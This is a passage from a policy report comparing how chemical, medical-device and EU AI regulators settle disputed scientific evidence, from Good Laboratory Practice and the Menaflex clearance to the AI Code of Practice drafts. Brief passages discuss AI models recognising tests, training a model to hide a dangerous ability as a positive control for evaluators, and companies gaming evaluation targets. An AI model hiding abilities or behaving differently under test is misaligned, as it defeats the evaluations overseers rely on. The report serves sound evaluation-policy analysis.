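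Under such rules an inspector can trace a body weight in the final report back to the original record, and an invented weight will have no such record. The rules do less to control how a laboratory interprets its results. When Industrial Bio-Test described one Monsanto product as "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft, Monsanto asked it to write "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and the laboratory agreed. Good records would let a regulator recount the tumours, but the regulator would still have to judge how many extra tumours justify the word "carcinogenic".

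This record-keeping matters internationally because of a 1981 OECD decision. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the Test Guidelines and under Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept the data. The Government of Canada notes that a further OECD decision in 1989 limited this requirement to data from countries that inspect their laboratories and audit studies. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

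Accepting a study here means only that a government must take it into account. The government still decides how to interpret the results. Two countries can therefore accept the same rat study and set different limits, and neither needs to pay for another experiment or accuse the other's laboratory of bad work.

### Grading individual studies

Assessors still have to decide how far to rely on each study. The most widely used method dates from 1997 and is named after its lead author, Klimisch. Assessors put each study into one of four categories: reliable without restriction, reliable with restriction, not reliable, or not assignable because the report lacks the necessary detail. They generally use studies in the first two categories and either exclude studies in the third or keep them only as supporting information.

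Under REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, companies grade the studies they submit. The top category favours studies that follow standard guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice. *Reliability and relevance evaluations of REACH data* (Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues, 2019) examined 349 summaries of studies on the effects of repeated doses, covering 60 substances. Of the 107 summaries in the top category, 91% reported compliance with Good Laboratory Practice, and the researchers could identify only one as academic research. Companies used 78% of the top-rated summaries as key evidence, compared with 27% of those in the second category.

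These figures show how closely the grade follows the paperwork, but they don't show that the grades are wrong, because the compliant studies may also have been better. The sample also wasn't representative of all registered chemicals, and one substance accounted for about a quarter of the summaries. *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)* (Kase, Korkaric and colleagues, 2016) provides a more direct test. Seventy-five risk assessors from 12 countries graded eight studies of harm to aquatic life, first with the Klimisch method and some months later with CRED, a new checklist that the researchers had developed themselves. No assessor graded the same study twice.

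Two of the eight documents, an industry report under Good Laboratory Practice and a journal article, reported the same zebrafish experiment. Assessors using the Klimisch method rated the industry report as more reliable. Those using CRED, which applies the same criteria to both kinds of document, rated the two about equally reliable.

The checklist also helped assessors notice faults. In one study, researchers tested an insecticide on algae at concentrations higher than can dissolve in water. Only one of the 17 assessors using the Klimisch method mentioned this, and that person still rated the study as usable. Six of the ten using CRED rated it unreliable, and nearly all of those six gave the concentration as a reason.

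Kase and colleagues also report a trend towards more agreement among assessors under CRED. Their index of agreement is the share of assessors who chose the most popular of the three conclusive grades, minus the average share for the other two. It averaged 45% under the Klimisch method and 56% under CRED. For the industry report on zebrafish, 44% of assessors using the Klimisch method chose the top grade, 56% the second and none the third, so the index is 56 − (44 + 0)/2 = 34%. Under CRED the shares were 16%, 21% and 63%, which gives 63 − (16 + 21)/2, or about 45%.

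Assessors using CRED agreed less, however, about whether the industry report was usable. Every assessor using the Klimisch method considered it usable, compared with 37% of those using CRED. The Klimisch group was unanimous partly because it had missed faults in the dosing and the controls. A regulator who wants assessors to agree should therefore check that they are not all overlooking the same problem. Even a detailed checklist left room for judgement. One assessor rejected a study that met 90% of the criteria, and another accepted one that met 47%.

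### The dispute over bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that mimics the hormone oestrogen, became the subject of a public dispute over how much weight regulators should give to Good Laboratory Practice. In 2008 the FDA issued a draft decision that people's current exposure was safe, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, had reached the same conclusion. Both relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies done under Good Laboratory Practice. Academic and government scientists had published hundreds of studies reporting harm to animals or cells at very low doses.

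Myers and colleagues, a group of 36 mostly academic scientists, accused the agencies of mistaking good record-keeping for good science. They point out that Good Laboratory Practice sets no standards for the quality of a study's design or the sensitivity of its measurements. Their best evidence concerns positive controls, in which researchers give some animals a substance known to cause the effect they are looking for, to check that the experiment can detect it. In two of the industry studies, the synthetic oestrogen used for this purpose had no effect on anything the researchers measured. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program concluded that these experiments had failed and refused to use them.

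Another industry study used a strain of rat that responds only to very high doses of oestrogen, at least 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. Women taking a contraceptive pill get about 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of the same hormone. If the rats barely react to a potent oestrogen, their failure to react to a weak one is little evidence that the weak one is safe. The newest industry study had a similar weakness. Its untreated mice also had prostates more than 70% heavier than other laboratories had reported, and Myers and colleagues took this as a sign that the researchers had weighed other tissue along with the prostate.

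Five US industry associations replied in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2009). They agreed that compliance should not be the sole criterion for choosing studies, but argued that compliant studies deserve more weight because regulators can inspect the raw data and repeat the analysis, whereas journal reviewers normally see only a summary. The associations added that most of the required test methods had been tested extensively in many laboratories. That claim fits poorly with the OECD's admission that its guidelines rest largely on methods that were never formally validated by current criteria.

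The two sides were defending different safeguards, and a regulator can ask for both. Access to raw data protects against error and fraud, while a positive control shows whether the experiment could have detected the effect. On bisphenol A the critics had the stronger case, because auditing cannot fix an experiment that is unable to detect oestrogen, and the associations did not address the failed controls in their letter. But the associations were right that a regulator who cannot see the raw data has to trust an academic laboratory's account of its results.

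Myers and colleagues also complained that the FDA seemed to judge each study alone, without asking whether other laboratories had confirmed it. Suppose an effect does not exist, but five laboratories each have a one-in-five chance of reporting it. Any one positive study is weak evidence, but the chance that all five report the effect is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. An assessor who rejects the studies one by one loses this information. The calculation fails if the laboratories share a fault, such as contaminated feed, or if journals publish positive results and the others go unpublished.

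For this reason regulators also weigh the evidence as a whole. Becker and colleagues list factors to weigh, including whether the studies corroborate each other and had enough statistical power, whether the effect is biologically plausible, and whether similar substances also cause it. Academic critics of the agencies could accept most of that list. But it has no formula for combining the factors, so two competent groups can use it and disagree.

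### Filling gaps with default assumptions

Even excellent animal studies don't directly show how a substance affects people at much lower doses, which is what regulators want to know. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors determine whether a substance can cause harm (hazard identification), estimate how much harm each dose causes (dose-response assessment), and estimate how much of it people take in (exposure assessment). They then combine these findings into an estimate of the risk to the public (risk characterisation). The committee treated the choice of a regulatory response as a separate matter that requires value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable.

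A default assumption is a rule fixed in advance for what a regulator assumes where evidence is missing or disputed. The best-known defaults convert an animal dose into a limit for people. Suppose the highest dose at which rats show no harmful effect is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. People may be more sensitive than rats, so the regulator divides by 10. Some people may also be more sensitive than the average person, so the regulator divides by 10 again:

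5 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.05 mg per kilogram a day

A 60 kg adult could then take in 3 mg a day. Nobody has measured either factor for this chemical. The regulator uses them so that experts do not have to reopen the general question of how rats differ from people for every new chemical.

A company with evidence that people are no more sensitive than rats to its chemical could ask the regulator to drop the first factor, which would raise the limit tenfold to 0.5 mg. The limit therefore depends on how strong the regulator requires such evidence to be. In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a later committee of the National Academies found that the EPA had acted reasonably in adopting defaults, because without them its staff might choose models case by case according to what was politically feasible. The committee also wanted the EPA to have principles for departing from defaults, since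 unprincipled exceptions would bring back the same problem. It recommended that the agency say when it was using a default, explain the scientific and policy reasons for it, and review each default regularly.

The committee could not agree on what those principles should be. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, spoke for members who wanted the EPA to give equal weight to whether a default is scientifically plausible and whether it is "conservative", meaning that it errs on the side of protecting health. Other members replied, in a text also published by the National Academies, that the EPA already chose its defaults this way, but they doubted the same test was suitable for deciding when to abandon one.

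The disagreement matters most when new evidence is good but incomplete. For example, a study might make it likely, though far from certain, that people are no more sensitive than rats to a solvent. A regulator who puts protection first would keep dividing the safe dose for rats by 10 as long as greater human sensitivity remained plausible, while one who wants the best current estimate would stop. The two could agree entirely about the study and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which more data cannot settle.

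Defaults also do not correct for weak experiments. Suppose a dose harms one rat in ten and untreated rats never show the effect. In a group of 10 rats, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none will be harmed. The researchers may then record that dose as safe. With 50 rats, the chance is about 0.5%. Smaller studies therefore tend to produce a higher "no-effect" dose and a more permissive limit, so a company gains if the regulator accepts insensitive tests. AI companies have a similar incentive when a low score on a dangerous-capability test lets them release a model with fewer safeguards.

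The calculation also assumes that smaller doses do less harm. Myers and colleagues cite research in which low and high doses of oestrogen had opposite effects on the prostate. If bisphenol A behaves the same way, researchers who test only high doses could miss the harmful range, and dividing their result by 100 might not give a safe dose.

### When two agencies disagree

Different agencies can go through all these stages and still publish contradictory opinions. Article 30 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, has dealt with this problem since 2002. Its earlier wording, which the UK's legislation website preserves in *Section 3 Operation* (2019), required EFSA to look out for possible conflicts with other scientific bodies and to contact those bodies early. If a substantive conflict remained with another EU agency, a scientific committee of the Commission or a national body,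 the two sides had to work together either to resolve it or to publish a joint document identifying the contentious issues and the uncertainties in the data.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457*, adopted on 26 November 2025, strengthened this duty. The two bodies must now try to resolve the conflict, and they write a joint report only if they fail. The report must also give the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method. According to the regulation's preamble, contradictory opinions had increased uncertainty for businesses and reduced public trust.

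The duty to give reasons is probably the most useful change. If two agencies relied on the same rat study and published limits of 0.05 and 0.5 mg, under the old wording they could have described the uncertainty about human sensitivity in general terms. Now they would have to explain that one divided by 10 for the difference between species and the other did not. The Commission could then choose between two assumptions, which is easier to defend in public than choosing between two agencies.

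The new rules set no deadline for agencies to produce a joint report, although *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)* proposed a six-month limit to the European Parliament. The Commission also gained the power to ask the European Chemicals Agency to propose a classification for a disputed substance, but only where EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether the substance meets the legal criteria for a hazard. This power would not cover a disagreement about a safe dose, or one between EFSA and a national institute.

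METR and Anthropic came close to producing such a report, though no law required it. In its published review, METR traced much of their disagreement to the wording of Anthropic's risk report. But METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed, whereas Article 30 requires both sides to explain their positions publicly.

### Applying the procedure to AI models

Good Laboratory Practice is the easiest part of the chemical system to copy. AI evaluators could write a plan before testing, name the person responsible, log every departure from the plan, and keep the prompts, settings, model version and full outputs for an auditor. Regulators could also copy the OECD's distinction between accepting data and accepting a conclusion, so that one country's AI regulator could rely on another's test records and still judge the risk for itself. Sharing records this way would be particularly useful where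 outside testers get only a few days with a model.

Positive controls would be useful too. A company could train a copy of its model to have a known dangerous ability, or to hide one, and give it to testers who do not know what to look for. If the testers miss the ability, the low score they gave the original model is as uninformative as the results from the insensitive rats. If they find it, regulators have more reason to trust the score, though a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

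Validation is harder to transfer to AI, because chemicals stay the same between tests. A laboratory can buy bisphenol A today, check its purity, and repeat an experiment from 2008. But companies replace AI models within months, and the OECD took about seven years just to write its guidance on validation. AI regulators would do better to validate a procedure for building and scoring tests than a particular set of questions. The OECD does something similar when it uses performance standards to assess modified versions of a validated method.

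The Solna principles also call for a detailed public protocol. Publishing the protocol does no harm in toxicology, because a chemical behaves the same way whether or not the test is public. But AI test questions can end up in training data, so evaluators have to keep some of them secret, which makes independent scrutiny harder. Toxicologists use code numbers to prevent technicians from recognising a chemical, but AI evaluators also have to prevent the model from recognising the test.

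The division by 100 has no direct counterpart in AI because it requires a dose-response curve. Toxicologists can give animals smaller doses of a chemical until the harm disappears, and can express human exposure in the same units. A model's ability has no such scale. If a model passes 62% of dangerous tasks, dividing by 100 gives 0.62%, which does not correspond to a safe level of ability. Training compute has a unit, but nobody has shown that a model trained with a tenth of the compute is a tenth as dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a safety margin, but companies cannot use the toxicologists' factors to set it.

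Regulators could still fix an assumption in advance. The security specialist in the earlier example guessed that weak testing had lowered the model's score by ten points. A regulator could turn that guess into a default by adding ten points whenever testers had limited time or access. The company would then have to add safeguards or pay for a better test. If skilled testers with full access raised the score only from 62% to 64%, the regulator would use 64% instead of adding ten points. As the 1994 committee advised the EPA, the regulator should also admit that the default is partly a policy choice, and publish in advance what evidence would be enough to replace it.

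## How do medical device regulators handle disputed tests?

Laboratories can run the same test on thousands of chemicals, but no single test would suit medical devices as different as a knee implant, a blood-oxygen monitor and a chatbot for people with depression. The FDA, which regulates devices in the United States, sets general rules for the evidence it accepts, and its staff use a lot of judgement in applying them to each device. The agency therefore also has procedures for companies and reviewers to challenge decisions they think are wrong.

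### What counts as valid scientific evidence

A company may send the FDA any evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence" to decide whether there is "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 860.7* (2012) defines this broadly, including well-controlled investigations, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. Qualified experts must be able to conclude from the evidence, "fairly and responsibly", that the device is safe and effective under its conditions of use. Good results from testing a thermometer on adults in hospital may therefore not be valid evidence for using it on newborns at home.

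The FDA does not accept isolated case reports, unsubstantiated opinions or reports with too little detail to assess as evidence that a device is safe or effective, but it may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. For example, a surgeon's account of one failed implant can start an inquiry.

A device counts as safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. A heart pump that sometimes causes strokes could meet this standard if most of its patients would otherwise die. To count as effective, a device must produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its target population. The evidence of effectiveness must come mainly from well-controlled investigations, unless the agency decides that other valid evidence is enough. A well-controlled investigation needs a clear objective, a way of choosing and assigning patients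 that limits bias, and a comparison with no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or historical records. It must also use a standardised device, which makes it hard for a company to redesign a product halfway through a trial and pool the results from both versions.

The company has to supply this evidence. The law puts new devices in Class III, the most heavily regulated class, until the FDA finds that a lower class is appropriate, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains in *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014). Class III devices need premarket approval, which generally requires extensive clinical research. As with the default assumptions in chemical regulation, a lack of evidence leads to stricter treatment.

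Companies can avoid premarket approval through 510(k) clearance if they show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called the "predicate". The two must have the same intended use, and the new device must either share the predicate's technology or come with evidence that it is as safe and effective. Companies therefore do not have to prove again what the FDA already accepts, but a weak predicate means a low standard for every later device compared with it.

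### Advisory panels and appeals

The FDA can ask a panel of outside experts for advice, and the panel applies the same rules of evidence as the agency. When a panel recommends how to classify an older type of device, it must summarise its reasons and data and identify the risks to health, so the FDA can check the panel's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

The FDA does not have to follow an advisory panel's recommendation. In FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), an internal investigation of a disputed clearance, officials described panel advice as a normal part of a review. They considered it abnormal to base a decision almost entirely on a panel's views, particularly if the agency's own reviewers disagree and nobody answers their concerns. In 510(k) cases, panels usually did not vote on whether two devices were equivalent, because by custom the FDA did not ask them to. Panels rarely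 saw such cases. One reviewer who had handled about 1,100 knew of only one that had gone to a panel.

A company that objects to a decision can appeal under section 10.75 of the FDA's regulations. The appeal goes first to the supervisor of the employee who made the decision and can go as high as the director of the FDA's device centre. The company can then ask the Commissioner, who heads the agency, to consider the appeal, but the Commissioner may decline. The same section also provides for a Dispute Resolution Panel for scientific controversies.

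FDA reviewers who disagree with their managers have a separate procedure for documenting and resolving the dispute. The FDA issued it in 1993 and, as of 2009, had last updated it in 1996. The investigators wanted a more detailed version that would clearly set out each dispute, its resolution and the routes of appeal. They also found that FDA regulations require the official record to cover dissenting views and managers' reasons for rejecting them.

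### The Menaflex knee implant

The investigation concerned the Menaflex, a mesh of cattle collagen for repairing the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. In the early 1990s reviewers told the manufacturer, ReGen Biologics, that the device would probably need premarket approval. ReGen began a randomised trial comparing the implant with the standard operation, in which a surgeon trims away the damaged cartilage. Reviewers concluded that the early results did not support the implant's effectiveness on the outcomes ReGen had chosen in advance.

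ReGen then switched to the 510(k) route, and the FDA rejected its first two applications. The second rejection, in August 2007, shows what the experts disagreed about. Surgeons looked inside the knees of patients with the implant a year after surgery and found, on average, 73% of the full amount of meniscus tissue. The FDA assumed 50% for the comparison group, whose knees nobody had re-examined. But the two groups did not differ in pain, function, patients' own assessments or X-ray findings. More precise tissue measurements would not have settled whether more tissue meant a better knee.

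The law limited the usefulness of the comparison with standard surgery. The FDA's lawyers advised that reviewers had to compare the implant with existing devices and had no legal basis for demanding proof of clinical benefit. ReGen eventually cited eleven of these existing devices, known as predicates, including a shoulder mesh that had limited evidence of effectiveness. The investigators called the problem "predicate creep", in which small differences between successive devices add up until the latest one has little in common with the first.

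Meanwhile, members of New Jersey's congressional delegation complained to the Commissioner about the FDA's handling of the case. ReGen filed a third application in July 2008, and Daniel Schultz, the director of the device centre, decided to consult a panel. The Commissioner wanted the panel to meet in about half the usual time, so its members received their papers one week in advance instead of three to five. ReGen also complained of unfair treatment, and Schultz agreed to bar the review team from speaking at the meeting. Other officials replaced the reviewers' questions for the panel with their own.

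This probably affected what the panel discussed. The FDA's analysis counted every harmful event related to the device, while ReGen counted the patients who had at least one. A patient who needed two further operations would count twice in the FDA's analysis and once in ReGen's. Only the statistician on the panel raised this difference during the deliberations. The other members largely agreed that the implant was basically safe and about as effective as its predicates, although members had repeatedly called comparison with the predicates impossible or meaningless.

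Every member of the review team still recommended rejection, and a separate group of FDA scientists had reached the same conclusion. Schultz cleared the implant on 18 December 2008. He explained the decision in a memorandum dated 20 December, which relies on the panel and does not address the reviewers' objections.

The investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the reviewers to change their recommendations. They could not determine how far outside pressure had affected the managers, largely because the managers had recorded so little of their reasoning. Because of the poor records, reviewers also could not tell which of ReGen's data had justified the clearance, which was a problem because another company had already cited the Menaflex as a predicate.

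A new FDA team then concluded that the implant was not equivalent to its predicates. A second outside panel generally considered it safe but had some concerns about whether it worked. The FDA rescinded the clearance in March 2011, and ReGen later went bankrupt. In September 2014, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the rescission was invalid. Congress had required public notice and a chance to comment before the FDA moved a device to another class, but the agency had relied instead on what it called its inherent authority. The FDA argued that political pressure had tainted the original decision, but the majority found no misconduct serious enough to justify an exception, even if the law allowed one.

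The dissenting judge, Cornelia Pillard, thought Congress had designed that procedure for cases where new information emerges, not for decisions that were wrong from the start. The majority worried that if the FDA could skip the procedure, it could avoid public comment whenever it changed its mind. Neither opinion had the court decide whether the implant worked. An AI regulator that accepts a company's evaluation and later finds it flawed could face the same problem, so the law should state how the regulator can reopen its decision.

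### Qualifying a tool for a context of use

Experts argued about the meaning of extra meniscus tissue while ReGen waited for a decision. The FDA's voluntary Medical Device Development Tools programme lets experts settle some measurement questions earlier. Before the programme existed, the agency assessed such tools separately for each device application, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*.

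Device companies, universities and other developers can propose a tool, and FDA charges no fee. According to FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Proposal Submission Content*, the proposal describes how the tool produces its result and states its context of use, including what the tool measures, how people should use it and its main limitations. The developer also submits a qualification package with supporting evidence. FDA then decides whether the tool can produce "scientifically plausible measurements" within that context.

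If the FDA qualifies the tool, it publishes a summary of the evidence and of the tool's advantages and limitations, without trade secrets. Companies can then use the tool in the same context without justifying it again. Developers can later submit more data and ask the FDA to widen that context.

In October 2017 the FDA qualified the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, which asks people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily lives. If the evidence for a questionnaire like this came from adults who filled it in themselves, a company could rely on the scores when testing a heart pump on similar adults. If the company tested a pump on children and had parents answer for them, it would have to show that the scores still meant the same thing.

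Qualification settles whether the score is a suitable measure in that setting, so reviewers can concentrate on what the result means for patients. It does not establish that a device works. The pump might leave patients' scores unchanged, or raise them by so little that experts dispute whether the improvement matters.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

Regulators can also settle a test method in advance by recognising a standard. A committee at a standards organisation agrees on the method, and a company can then show that its device meets the standard instead of defending its own method. An FDA paper for an advisory panel lists an international standard, ISO 80601-2-61, for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger or ear. Most medical oximeters reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, and their makers test them on people to confirm their accuracy.

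The European Union leaves more of the review to outside organisations. Notified bodies, which national authorities designate, assess higher-risk devices before sale. For some of the riskiest devices, they must also consult an expert panel about the clinical evidence. The panel's opinion is not binding, but a notified body that departs from it must explain why. In the Menaflex case, Schultz needed to explain why he had overruled his own staff. A rule like this would not have required him to, because he followed the panel.

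Pulse oximeters passed the accepted accuracy tests but worked less well for some patients. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* cites 2020 research in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood. The researchers found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. A doctor who trusts a falsely high reading may delay giving oxygen.

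An average can hide such a problem. Suppose a standard allows a root-mean-square error of up to 3 percentage points, and a company tests its oximeter on ten people. The reading is off by 1 point for the eight people with light skin and 4 points too high for the two with dark skin. The overall error is √[(8 × 1² + 2 × 4²)/10] = 2 points, so the oximeter passes. Yet a patient with dark skin and a true oxygen level of 87% would get a reading of 91%. If the company tested a thousand people in the same proportions, the oximeter would still pass. Testers have to report each group's error separately to find the fault.

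In 2013 the FDA recommended that companies test pulse oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but it did not require this. Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters for Skin Tone Bias* describes a Johns Hopkins study of the FDA's clearance summaries, which found that 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1% before the recommendation. Some companies may have tested a diverse group without the summary mentioning it, but a doctor could not have known this from reading most of the summaries.

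In January 2025 the FDA proposed recommending that companies test oximeters on more people and measure skin tone both by comparing skin with a colour chart (the Monk Skin Tone Scale) and by calculating an angle from instrument readings of skin colour. Oximeters that perform comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement on the label. The agency promised to review existing devices within 30 days if they need only new data and a new label.

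Recognising a standard can end arguments about a test method long before anyone has shown that the method works for everybody. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) was still a draft in April 2026, and even the final version will be non-binding. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a response by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and other specialists, who considered the draft a great step forward but warned that it could cause unintended harm unless it was refined. They also noted that researchers had first reported the problem nearly 40 years earlier.

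### Devices that use generative AI

Testers can check an oximeter against a blood sample, but they have no comparable check for a therapy chatbot. The chatbot may receive any question and answer it in many ways, and experts will disagree about some of those answers. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first discussed generative AI devices in November 2024. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reports that participants sometimes disagreed about what the agency should do.

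The committee returned to the subject on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-based devices, none for a mental health condition, according to *The AI Chatbot Is In* by the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara. Members discussed what evidence companies should provide before sale and how to monitor the devices afterwards. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the chair, Ami Bhatt, excluded widely available generative AI tools from the meeting's focus. The committee was there to discuss products with a stated medical purpose, although a person in distress might use a general chatbot much as they would a therapy device.

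On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. Digital Health Insights quotes its warning that methods for testing software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate. The paper proposes assessing a device's competence, based loosely on how health systems evaluate and license clinicians. Companies would test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. For example, a company might give a chatbot written descriptions of patients with chest pain, and then have nurses check the advice it gives to real patients. This second step would address a gap like the one between the virology quiz and the laboratory trial.

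The amount of evidence the FDA requires could depend on the risk. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would consider what the software does and what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer. A program that explains a cholesterol result would rank well below one that adjusts an insulin dose by itself. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels relate to the three existing classes of device. Two experts could therefore agree on a chatbot's risk and still disagree about whether 200 test conversations were enough.

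The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the company monitored it closely afterwards. It is already trying a version of this in a pilot programme called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

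Many such devices will run on a general-purpose model from another company. Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, and the agency does not judge the underlying model separately. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file, which device manufacturers could cite with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that manufacturers would still have to show that their devices were safe and effective. If the developer updates the model, the manufacturer's earlier tests may no longer apply, so the FDA also asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates.

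The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two-part risk assessment but asked the FDA to refine it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools.

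These proposals are not yet rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came several years later.

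### Models without a single intended use

The FDA can ask whether a device works for its stated purpose and whether its probable benefits outweigh its risks for a defined group of patients. A regulator cannot simply adopt this benefit-risk test under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to the general-purpose model itself. People may use the same model to write a poem, repair software or plan an attack. It has no target population, and the people who benefit are often not those who bear the risk.

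A regulator could, however, define a context of use for each evaluation. For example, it could accept the Virology Capabilities Test as a way to decide which models need a laboratory trial, but not as proof that novices can make a virus. The context could specify that the questions must be unpublished, that testers must switch off the model's safeguards, and that a low score counts only if the testers had enough time and suitable tools. Companies and regulators would then argue about those conditions once, before a release depended on the answer.

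Such an acceptance would need an expiry date or an upper limit. A heart-failure questionnaire from 2017 can remain useful because patients' symptoms have not changed much, but METR's software tasks stopped giving precise results as models improved. A regulator could withdraw a test once the best models pass, say, 90% of its tasks, and require companies to use a harder one.

Predicate creep is also a risk for AI. A regulator might accept a new model because it is only slightly more capable than the previous one. If each model scored 5% higher than the last on some measure of dangerous ability, ten steps would raise the score by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single comparison would look alarming. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline would prevent this, as long as the test could still measure the difference.

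The Menaflex record suggests that an official who overrules a reviewer should answer the reviewer's main objections in writing before announcing the decision. The same rule would be useful when outside experts, such as the EU's Scientific Panel on AI, disagree with a regulator's staff. A written answer takes little effort, and it lets a later reviewer see whether the official weighed the evidence differently or missed something.

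Monitoring after release would work for some AI risks but not others. If none of 3,000 monitored patients suffers a particular harm, the FDA can be 95% confident that the harm's rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Regulators could estimate the rates of common harms from AI models, such as bad medical advice, in a similar way. They could not wait for data on a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, because a single case would be a catastrophe. A company also cannot recall a model after people have downloaded its weights, though it can stop selling a knee implant.

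## How did the EU code of practice turn unsettled science into duties?

The experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice wanted rules that would still work for models nobody had built yet, so they could not accept an evaluation once and leave it in use for years, as the FDA can with a heart-failure questionnaire. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models but does not explain what makes an evaluation good, and researchers did not agree on that either. The drafters had about nine months. They defined the quality every test should have, tied methods to the latest research, added a margin for error and made companies explain their choices, but they did not make any particular test compulsory.

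### Who wrote the Code

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, chose independent experts to lead four working groups. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence (including no financial interests) and a balance of genders and regions. Three of the groups, led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluation.

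Nearly 1,000 people took part, as Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The drafters received 427 submissions before writing the first draft, 354 on that draft and 336 on the next. Companies that develop models also had their own workshops with the chairs.

The certification company NQA dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December. The chairs warned that some passages in the second draft were unchanged only because nobody had got to them yet. A third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to LexisNexis (2025). The AI Act called for a finished text by 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

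### From percentages to principles

Commenters on the first draft asked what "scientific rigour" and "state-of-the-art model evaluations" would mean. The chairs provided definitions and numerical targets, called key performance indicators, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024. They proposed that 75% of the evaluations in a company's report on a model should show high internal and external validity. For the gravest risks, 80% should be state of the art and half should have been reproduced. Companies should report the uncertainty of every evaluation. The chairs called these figures preliminary.

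Such targets are easy to check but also easy to game. Suppose five of a company's eight evaluations are valid, or 62.5%. The company could reach 75% by repairing one of the weak tests. It could also get there by adding four simple question sets that nobody would fault, which makes nine out of twelve, and leaving all three weak tests as they were. A percentage target also depends on experts agreeing about which evaluations are valid, and they often disagree about that.

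In March the chairs removed the targets and told participants not to expect them in the final text. In their notes to the European Commission's third draft, they repeatedly describe the targets as "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a target without serving its purpose. One target had called for a company's engineering hours on elicitation for the gravest risks to reach 75% of the hours on its largest project outside safety. A company could have met it by splitting that largest project in two. The chairs thought the measure didn't suit the size and structure of many companies and was insufficient in any case.

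The March draft replaced the percentages with a requirement that results be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or by a journal in the top quarter of its field. The chairs conceded that existing scientific standards "might not be flawless". Caban's survey of papers on agent evaluation found many gaps in reporting, which supports that caution. The final chapter drops the comparison with conferences and journals.

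| Subject | December 2024 draft | March 2025 draft | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of evaluations | Target of 75% with high internal and external validity | Standard of a major conference or leading journal | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
| Elicitation | State of the art, with targets for engineering hours | State of the art, in proportion to the risk | At least state of the art, matching likely misusers |
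| Time for testers | "Enough time" | 20 business days as a possible sign of enough | 20 business days as an example for most cases |
| External evaluation before release | Only if the company could not show that the model added no risk, or lacked expertise | Required unless the model was sufficiently safe | Required unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or no qualified evaluator is available |
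| Safety margin | "Considerable" | Numerical where possible | "Appropriate" to the risk |

### The argument over external evaluators

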